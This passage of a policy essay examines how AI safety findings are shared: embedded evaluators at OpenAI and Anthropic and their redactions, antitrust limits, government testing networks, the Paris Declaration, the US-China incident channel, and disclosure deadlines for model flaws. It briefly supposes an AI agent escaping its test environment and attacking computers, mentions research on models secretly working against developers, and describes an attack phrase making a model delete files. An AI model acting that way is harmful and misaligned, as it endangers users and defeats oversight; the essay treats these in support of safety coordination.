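Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits on its own work "meta-transparency" and describes this right as an essential part of the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes two other conditions of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms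 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public reads about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of seven principles the company published in September. The request is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that people could exploit, provided the delay has a limit. There is less reason to delay a report that finds OpenAI's tests too easy, because it would help an attacker much less.

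Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but wrote that the terms fell short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms may improve, because Transluce has arranged with OpenAI to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

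METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how such terms work in practice. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build new ones might improve its models faster than anyone can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

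METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measure, an index that combines many tests into one score, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

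METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He also noted that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

All these conclusions were published, but much of the evidence for them was not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing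 what had been redacted.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one. If the missing pages explained which uses of AI had sped up research the most, other companies could copy them, and the industry might move faster at a time when Anthropic was asking it to slow down. But Anthropic would also have ordinary business reasons to keep a successful research method from its competitors. It would make the same redactions for either reason, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

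The redactions also hid evidence that was hard to interpret, which other experts would normally want to examine for themselves. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was among those who regretted not being able to examine it.

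Even so, the public learned something through the arrangement that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

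The public version was not false, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only readers of both versions could know how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

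Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR studied the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Companies may find it easier to let an evaluator describe their models' faults than the methods that give the companies a competitive lead, though two reports are not enough to establish a pattern.

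### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Sharing jailbreaks restricts competition very little, since every company can still build and sell what it likes. An agreement to delay a new model is much riskier legally, because customers might pay more or wait longer for a better product. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted developers to be able to pause work together if one of them discovered a dangerous capability. Such a pause is probably the hardest kind of cooperation to defend in court.

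On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver, and Lehane said much the same to an audience in Washington.

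Congress was considering a limited exemption. According to Kitson, a bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly added to a defence act, would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The bill had little chance of passing before the end of the year. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had argued for clearer legal protections to encourage responsible sharing.

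For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that agreed on prices or kept out a new competitor, and the Forum has already shared jailbreaks for more than a year without one.

Companies can learn from guidance what the government regards as legal, but private customers can still sue, and a company that loses such a case in the United States can owe three times the damage it caused. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise researchers to keep quiet. Guidance is probably enough for reports of flaws and attacks, which have little to do with price or supply. Companies that want to agree on a pause would need a law, or a government order that applied to all of them.

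The drug companies behind the shared SNP map avoided the problem by making their data public. AI companies can publish a safety method but not a working jailbreak. An independent evaluator is a partial substitute, since each company can show it confidential material without showing a rival. Some legal risk remains, because courts can find an illegal agreement among competitors even when each dealt only with the same middleman.

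### Bargaining without a second supplier

The genome consortium could get around Celera's restrictions by sequencing the same genome and releasing the sequence for free. An AI safety consortium could not use this approach with a company that refused to join. It would have to train its own frontier model, and it would still learn only about that model, not the company's.

It would also often lack the computing power for its own experiments. METR and Transluce both refuse payment from the companies they assess, yet METR used Anthropic's models free of charge and Transluce will run its tests on computers that OpenAI pays for. Company staff also make many findings first, because they see failures during training long before a customer could.

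The consortium would have some bargaining power. Anyone can test a released model, so a company that refuses access cannot stop outsiders from finding many of the model's faults. The consortium could offer its members reports of attacks on others, and independent assessments that customers and governments would trust more than a company's own. It could also name companies that refuse access. But this gives it less power than Collins and Patrinos had when they threatened Germany, because a leading AI company needs the consortium less than the consortium needs it.

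Promises are not an adequate substitute for bargaining power. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Celera largely broke its promise to Congress to release data quarterly. Two months after Altman pledged employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements that offered less.

A good reply to this pessimism is that AI companies have a shared interest that Celera and the public project lacked. Celera could have sold more subscriptions if the public project had setbacks, whereas if one AI company's model helps someone cause a disaster, every other developer can expect angry customers and stricter laws. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on others, so a company that warns its rivals can reasonably hope for warnings in return. Companies seem to recognize this, since they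 signed the Forum's agreement voluntarily.

The companies' shared interest is strongest against outside attacks, because they face the same attackers. It is weaker when a company discovers an embarrassing fault of its own, because admitting the fault hurts only that company and mostly benefits others. A company may even gain customers from a rival's smaller accidents.

However, companies have an interest in withholding findings about how to improve models faster. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence because rivals might learn from it. A consortium should therefore expect companies to share attacks fairly willingly, to share their own failures only under some pressure, and not to volunteer evidence about their fastest research methods.

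### Terms for company members

Every company that reads the others' findings should have to share the same kind of findings on the same schedule. Celera used the public data while giving little back, and the Forum's voluntary agreement seems to allow a member to learn about others' jailbreaks while sharing few of its own. A company that stopped reporting could lose access to the others' reports.

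Someone needs to check compliance with such a rule, because nobody outside a company can see a finding it has not reported. The evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do this. METR might compare a company's internal list of serious failures with what the company sent to the consortium, and publish whether the two matched without describing the failures. The duty to report should apply to whatever a company finds, with no minimum number of reports, so that small developers could join and no company would pad its list with trivial faults.

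Being large or helping to pay for the consortium should not entitle a company to read findings early. The German drug companies lost such a privilege in 1997. When a flaw is found in a model, every AI developer whose model has that flaw does need early notice so that it can fix it, whether or not it is a member. But developers do not need early access to new safety methods or to assessments of their competitors.

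A consortium could send an outside developer the one report that concerned its model and keep the rest of the collection for members. This would change the Forum's present practice, in which only the six members receive warnings. The outside developer would benefit without contributing, but without the report its users would remain exposed to an attack that six large companies already knew how to stop.

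Redaction is the most difficult term to settle. Companies should have to give a specific reason for each redaction, for example, that the passage would help an attacker, identify a person or reveal a trade secret. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already rules out redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But a list of permitted reasons does little to limit redaction if the company alone decides whether a reason applies. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and explain how they affected its report, but it could not restore the redacted evidence.

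Someone other than the company should therefore make the final decision after reading the full text. The committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board comes closest to this now, since it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI. A small panel appointed by the consortium would be more credible if it excluded staff and shareholders of all AI companies. It would need people who understand both security and how models are trained.

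The panel would sometimes decide against publication. After reviewing METR's evidence, it might well have agreed that details of Anthropic's research methods should stay private. It could then have considered whether a summary would be safe to publish, or whether a second team of evaluators should review the evidence under the same conditions and report whether they agreed with the conclusion. Either step would have given the public more information than it has now, without giving rivals a method to copy.

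A company might refuse to join on these terms, or join and show its evaluators less. The consortium could reduce that risk by limiting the panel's power at first to weakness reports and danger measurements, where the companies' interests overlap most. It could also let companies remove trade secrets from the report, provided that a published note disclosed the removal. It should still require every company to contribute, because the others would have less reason to report anything if one company could read without contributing.

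## What governments share about AI safety

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, so they do not have to rely entirely on what companies tell them. Some of these institutes work together. In the autumn of 2026, nine governments promised to publish some of their test results and discussed warning one another about serious incidents. The United States and China did not join them, but agreed on a warning channel of their own.

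### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

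The members ran a pilot test with two software packages that Britain and Singapore had already built, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues noted in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Such software sends a model a set of questions and scores the answers, so institutes that use the same package can compare their results. Members later tested models in several languages and published the results. An international group suits this work because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and Kenyan testers are more likely to notice the failure.

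The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release and published a technical report in December 2024. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration, meaning joint work towards a shared goal. They use "coordination" when governments only state shared views or pursue the same aims separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in Seoul in 2024. Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far is coordination, whereas the genome project was collaboration, since its laboratories divided up one genome and checked one another's work.

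### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

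The signatories to the text on Government.nl agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also promise a shared repository that anyone can use, which "could encompass" instructions for attacking a model to find its faults, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

The standard format may be the most useful part. Suppose one institute gives its testers a single attempt to get past a safeguard and reports that 5% succeed, while another allows ten attempts and reports 20%. Nobody can tell from these figures which model is safer. If both institutes had to report the number of attempts, and preferably use the same number, readers could compare the models.

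The declaration's weak point is the word "non-sensitive". The signatories did not define it or name anyone to apply it, so presumably each will decide for itself. That could cause disagreements even between friendly governments. Suppose the British institute tests a model from Mistral, a French company, and finds that its safeguards often fail when people write in Welsh. The institute might think it safe to publish this without the exact prompts, while Mistral might consider the finding sensitive, and the French government might agree. All three have accepted the declaration, but it does not give any of them the authority to decide.

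The Bermuda delegates avoided this problem because a computer could apply their rule. Deciding whether a finding is sensitive takes judgement, and the person deciding may have something to lose from publication. The declaration allows a government to withhold a finding for a good reason, such as hiding a weakness in its own power grid, or for a bad one, such as protecting a national company from bad publicity.

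The signatories mention benchmarking tools as material for the repository, but test questions can lose their value once they are public. Institutes will therefore sometimes have a good reason to withhold harmless material.

The signatories dealt with incidents separately and in vaguer terms. They made a general commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. This information covers cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and early signs of serious harm, and could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. They also saw value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help, but did not promise to create one. They set no deadline for warnings and did not specify who should receive them.

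The two promises could complement each other, since governments could publish harmless findings and send dangerous ones privately to the people who need them. But the signatories have not yet designed the private channel. American officials found in 2012 that such a channel is hard to build after a dangerous finding has arrived.

The declaration is firmer on some other points. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, including those in training or internal use. Governments promised secure channels through which company employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels may matter for information sharing because an employee may be the only person able to tell a government that a company has left out a finding. But the signatories set no penalty for failing to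 publish, whereas a genome laboratory that held back its sequence risked losing its grant.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made their own agreement in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that the two countries planned to improve crisis communications between their armed forces.

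Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

Chinese state media recognised the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said time had been very short and the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. First they would have to agree on what counted as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. According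 to the commentary, without reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about their differences. In September, President Donald Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

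A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement covers military conduct and does not require either side to share information with the other. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two sides still disagreed over AI chips and export controls.

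Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, no account had appeared of a separate November session or of anyone using the incident channel.

The channel could still be valuable because it requires very little trust. If an AI agent from an American laboratory escaped its test environment and began attacking Chinese computers, American officials could explain that this was an accident without revealing how the agent worked. But because each government decides when to call, neither can use the channel to find out what the other has chosen not to mention.

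### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research are least risky to share with a rival country. They considered four dangers. Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It might help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. Finally, it might give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

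They then compared four areas of research and judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas within each pair.

Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. This is relatively safe because the two sides can agree beforehand on exactly what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution.

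It still carries some risk. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see how its security works. A rival that helps design the checking system might build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws in them, so that someone is likely to discover any backdoor.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing them mostly requires knowledge that all sides already have, so it reveals little and gives nobody access to another country's models. The danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write international standards that favour their own industries, which can make negotiations less scientific.

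Infrastructure includes testing software and large shared computers for research. The basic testing software seems safe to share. A shared computer is riskier, because people could use it to build a dangerous system as well as to study one, and any partner might tamper with it.

Evaluation methods are difficult to share partly because they may help a rival improve its models. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques that do this can also be useful to developers. One early technique, telling a model to think step by step, made models much better at many tasks, and developers later built this instruction into some of their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a government that wants the ability a way to measure its progress.

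Rival governments could probably work together to test whether models make up facts or show bias, and they could write a shared set of questions without giving each other access to their models. But testing whether a model can attack computer networks may require knowledge that neither government wants to reveal.

The ranking is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. This matters because the safest areas for cooperation may also be the ones where governments learn least. Sharing a definition of an incident carries little risk, but a government would learn much more about the danger it faces from another country's test results. Bessent's proposed exchange falls somewhere between these two examples. The two countries could share their protocols for organising tests before release without sharing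 the tests or the results.

Sharing safety methods with an enemy has some precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. An AI safety method that stops a model from copying itself to other computers might be worth sharing for the same reasons, unless it also made the model more capable.

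American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. In 2017, Chinese researchers overtook British ones as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on the subject, though most American papers in the field have no foreign authors.

### Would the threat of exclusion still work?

The genome project's two main funders could credibly threaten to continue without Germany, because they paid for nearly all the human sequencing and could see when a laboratory was holding back data.

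Neither condition holds for AI. Private companies pay for most of the work on frontier models, and no two public funders could take their place. A consortium that excluded China would lose one of the two leading AI powers. Its members could still test Chinese models after their release, but they would not learn what Chinese developers had seen during training. Excluding the United States would be worse, because it would cut the consortium off from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

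Breaches would also be much harder to see, because a government that keeps a danger measurement to itself leaves no gap in a public database. Better verification might eventually help, for example by proving that a laboratory had reported a test result accurately. But the methods are still immature, and most check claims that somebody has made, so they would be of little use in finding a result that nobody had reported.

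The American government does have the power to cut off access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. A foreign institute testing one of them could have lost nearly three weeks of work, regardless of its agreement with Anthropic. A consortium that studies American models would therefore need a commitment from the US government as well as from the companies.

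This power is greatest over countries without frontier models, many of which are American allies. It is less useful against China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Yet Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Even if he was right, the restrictions have given China a strong reason to build substitutes, and if it succeeds, it will have less to fear from exclusion.

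An excluded country would still read whatever the consortium published, just as German companies could have gone on reading the public sequence. It might also form a rival group with its own standards, or stop sending warnings, as Indonesia stopped sending flu samples in 2007 when it thought it was getting too little in return.

The Chinese government has already objected to being left out. On 16 November a reporter asked its Foreign Ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). This is standard diplomatic language, and China also restricts sharing, as its rules on genetic material show. But the reply suggests how China would explain refusing to cooperate with a consortium that had not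 invited it.

### One rule, several circles or an open core

A consortium could organise its membership in at least three ways. To compare them, suppose Japan's institute discovers a phrase that makes a popular Chinese model delete the files on any computer it controls. Anyone can download the model, and businesses in dozens of countries use it. The Chinese developer can best repair it.

Under a uniform rule, all members would share the same findings at the same time and read everything the others shared. If China were a member, its developer could start work on a repair immediately. A uniform rule is simple, and it prevents members from bargaining for private advantages the way the German drug companies did. It also gives Sierra Leone the same information as the United Kingdom. These strengths made the rule a good one for DNA sequence.

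But every government would receive the phrase too, including any that wanted to use it to attack other countries' computers, so Japan would probably not submit the finding on those terms. Members would soon share only what they were willing to show the government they trusted least. They could avoid this by admitting only close allies, but then the Chinese developer would be outside the group, and Japan would have no agreed way to tell it about the flaw.

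A consortium with several circles would give its members different levels of access. Japan might send the phrase to an inner circle of governments with strong security and good relations, and a summary to everyone else. The best argument for this is that somebody could study the most dangerous evidence. Otherwise, each government may well keep its evidence to itself, and then nobody else can check it or combine it with findings from elsewhere. Countries could also start in an outer circle and move inwards as they earned the others' trust.

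The strongest objection to these circles is that the inner members would decide who could join them, probably on political grounds. The NIH's ban on sharing genomic data with certain countries applies to Chinese scientists no matter how carefully they handled the data before. Countries in the outer circle would have to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence, even though their own businesses might be using the faulty model. Japan's allies would also know about a flaw that the Chinese developer did not, and their intelligence agencies might be tempted to leave it unrepaired.

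Any country could join an open core of a few shared tasks. Members would use the same definition of an incident, publish safety methods that add little to a model's capabilities, work together on verification, and warn one another about serious flaws. If Japan found a phrase that could make a Chinese model delete files, for example, it would send the phrase privately to the developer. It would tell the other governments only that the model might delete files and that users should limit its access to their computers until a repaired version was ready.

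This plan requires the least trust. It relies mainly on the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues considered easiest for rivals to cooperate on, and on the kind of warning that the United States and China have already agreed to in principle. It could also continue through a bad year in relations between the two countries, because neither would be giving the other anything it badly wanted to keep secret. Free riding would do little harm, since a country that used a published safety method without contributing any would still make its models safer.

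Its critics can fairly reply that it leaves out the most important evidence, because governments would not have to share their measurements of how much a model helps someone build a weapon. They could sign up, send a few representatives to discuss definitions, and point to their membership whenever anyone asked what they were doing about AI. Even the warnings are risky, because telling dozens of governments that a model has a serious flaw shows any hackers among them where to look.

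The open core still seems the best place to start, because it is the only one of the three that both the United States and China might join and stick to. But the consortium should include more than that. Governments that trust one another could form a smaller group to exchange weakness reports and danger measurements under the same rules for every member. No member should read findings before the others, however much it pays. This part of the genome project's membership rule still makes sense for AI, although the threat of exclusion that enforced it would be far weaker.

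The circle should publish its conditions for admission. These should mainly concern a country's security and its record of sharing, though members could reasonably ask whether its government can force scientists to hand over what they receive. Published conditions would give an excluded country a way to qualify, which a list of friendly countries would not, though the list would be easier to draw up.

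A country that broke the circle's rules, such as by using a reported flaw to attack someone, should lose access to the sensitive reports. It should still get warnings about models that its people use or its companies make. Withholding these warnings would punish hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, and would leave the flaw unfixed on every other computer running the same model.

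## Release and credit rules for each kind of AI safety finding

The Bermuda Principles could apply one deadline to everything because the genome laboratories all released the same kind of data. An AI safety consortium would have to handle safety methods, test material, weakness reports and danger measurements, and a deadline that suits one kind of finding could do real damage if applied to another. The examples below follow one finding of each kind for about 90 days. The laboratories and results are invented.

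### A method that can go to everyone

A laboratory in Lyon develops a training routine that teaches an office assistant model to admit when it has skipped part of a task. On day 1 the laboratory puts its code and notes in a database that all consortium members can read. A second laboratory begins repeating the work on a different model, so that the Lyon laboratory learns of any mistakes early. The second laboratory also tests whether the routine has made the model much better at anything besides honesty.

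That test needs a time limit, perhaps 30 days. Without one, a nervous reviewer could always ask for another check, because many training improvements make a model slightly more useful. If the second laboratory finds no large gain in dangerous abilities, the method becomes public on day 30, and developers anywhere may be using it by day 90. If the gain is large, the method goes to the panel that handles dangerous findings.

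There is little reason to publish a safety method immediately. Researchers looking for genes could use rough DNA sequence despite its gaps, but a developer that relied on a faulty safety method might release a model it wrongly believed to be safe.

Credit is fairly simple here. A description of the method is already a scientific article, so Lyon can publish it under its own name on day 30. Lyon risks losing credit only during the first month, when other members can read its unpublished work. The dated database entry would show who was first, and members could agree not to publish on the method before Lyon does.

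### Test questions that have to stay hidden

A laboratory in Nairobi writes 400 questions about fictional railway timetables to test whether models invent trains that aren't listed. If it published the questions immediately, next year's models could be trained on them and pass from memory.

On day 1, therefore, only the authors and a custodian have the questions. The custodian is a consortium office that stores and runs tests. Other members learn the subject, the number of questions and the scoring method. A second laboratory checks the answer key in confidence, because outsiders can't point out wrong answers.

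Even running the test exposes its questions. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the custodian has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. The developer should have to promise to delete them, and the custodian should hold some questions in reserve in case the developer keeps them anyway.

By day 90 the public has a description of the test, 40 sample questions and every model's score. The samples help to reveal memorisation later. If a new model answers 38 of the 40 published questions correctly but only 216 of the 360 hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the samples, perhaps by accident.

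The hidden test questions should become public when the best models answer nearly all of them correctly, or after two years at the latest. Until then, outsiders cannot check them for bias. The test's authors put their names on its public description, and anyone who reports a score should cite that description. A popular test could be cited for years, so its authors may get more credit than the biologists who released DNA sequence and received a footnote.

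### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Rules for weakness reports could start from coordinated disclosure, which software security researchers have practised for about thirty years. Someone who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, then tells the public once it is fixed or a set time has passed. This gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw before it becomes public, and a deadline that encourages them to act quickly.

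The usual deadline has been 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, followed a version of this rule called the *90+30 policy*. It gave a company 90 days to issue a patch, then gave users 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. If the company issued a patch on day 47, the details became public on day 77. If it had no patch by day 90, Project Zero normally published the details anyway.

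Project Zero adopted a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. The team will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has fixed it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The few exceptions include flaws that attackers are already using.

Project Zero changed the rule because of AI. Attackers with AI tools are more likely to find the same flaw independently, and they can study a patch and work out almost immediately what it fixes. Waiting 30 days after a patch had therefore created a false sense of secrecy. The team also now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it has less time to argue with companies about whether each one counts as fixed. A computer can apply the new rule, as it could the Bermuda rule.

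Three days later Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for software makers to deal with flaws that its models find. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Silvanovich rejects setting deadlines by severity, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it.

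Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because software companies warned that a sudden cut could expose users to unrepaired flaws. Some companies might also decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. A consortium that included small AI developers would have the same problem.

### Why a model's flaw is harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that disclosure practices from software security would suit AI. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. They argued that publication helps attackers most when they can use the information but could not have found it themselves, and that it helps defenders when an effective fix exists and can spread easily.

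Software usually does well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Locks do badly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication improves security less in AI than in software, because they thought much AI misuse was more like the locks. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch could stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

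They were mainly discussing research that people could misuse, rather than faults in a particular model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for all its users at once, much as it would repair a website. But the test is still useful, because many weaknesses in models cannot be fully repaired.

A software flaw is usually either present or absent, but a flaw in a model can become less frequent without disappearing. If a model reveals private information in 8% of test conversations before retraining and in 0.5% afterwards, someone has to decide whether that counts as fixed. Retraining may also fix the examples in the report but miss others like them. The developer cannot repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

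Many models may also share the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. Researchers said that when a flaw affected several developers' models, they often had to report it to each developer separately, on forms that asked for different information. One form had 53 fields. The paper found little evidence that developers passed these reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. It concluded that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

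Their remedy is a single form that can send a report to many developers, security agencies and databases at once. It accepts any kind of flaw, an approach they took from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. By default the system keeps no copy, since a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres where developers could subscribe to reports about particular models. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a way for developers to tell one another about risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum now does some of this for its six members.

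### A weakness report from day 1 to day 90

A laboratory in Seoul discovers that a model used by online shops sometimes gives one customer another customer's address. On day 1, the laboratory sends the full report to the developer and to the consortium's coordinator. The coordinator runs the same test on other companies' models and finds the fault in two of them, so the companies that developed them also receive the report, whether or not they are consortium members.

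Within a week, an entry appears in a public register. Project Zero already keeps a similar register, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial. About a week after making a report, the team lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The entry for Seoul's finding would name the three developers and give a deadline of day 45, without describing the fault.

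On day 45 the public learns what kind of fault it is, which models have it, how often it occurred before and after any repair, and what the shops should do. The announcement goes out even if a developer has repaired nothing, because a shop can switch off a faulty assistant. Seoul's researchers put their names on the announcement.

The test conversations stay private for now. The consortium should not follow Project Zero in publishing the technical details on a deadline, because a working attack on a model that nobody can fully repair could remain useful to attackers for years. Researchers elsewhere who want to study the fault can apply for the conversations, much as geneticists apply to an access committee. On day 90, and every 90 days thereafter, someone independent of the developers reviews whether the conversations can be published.

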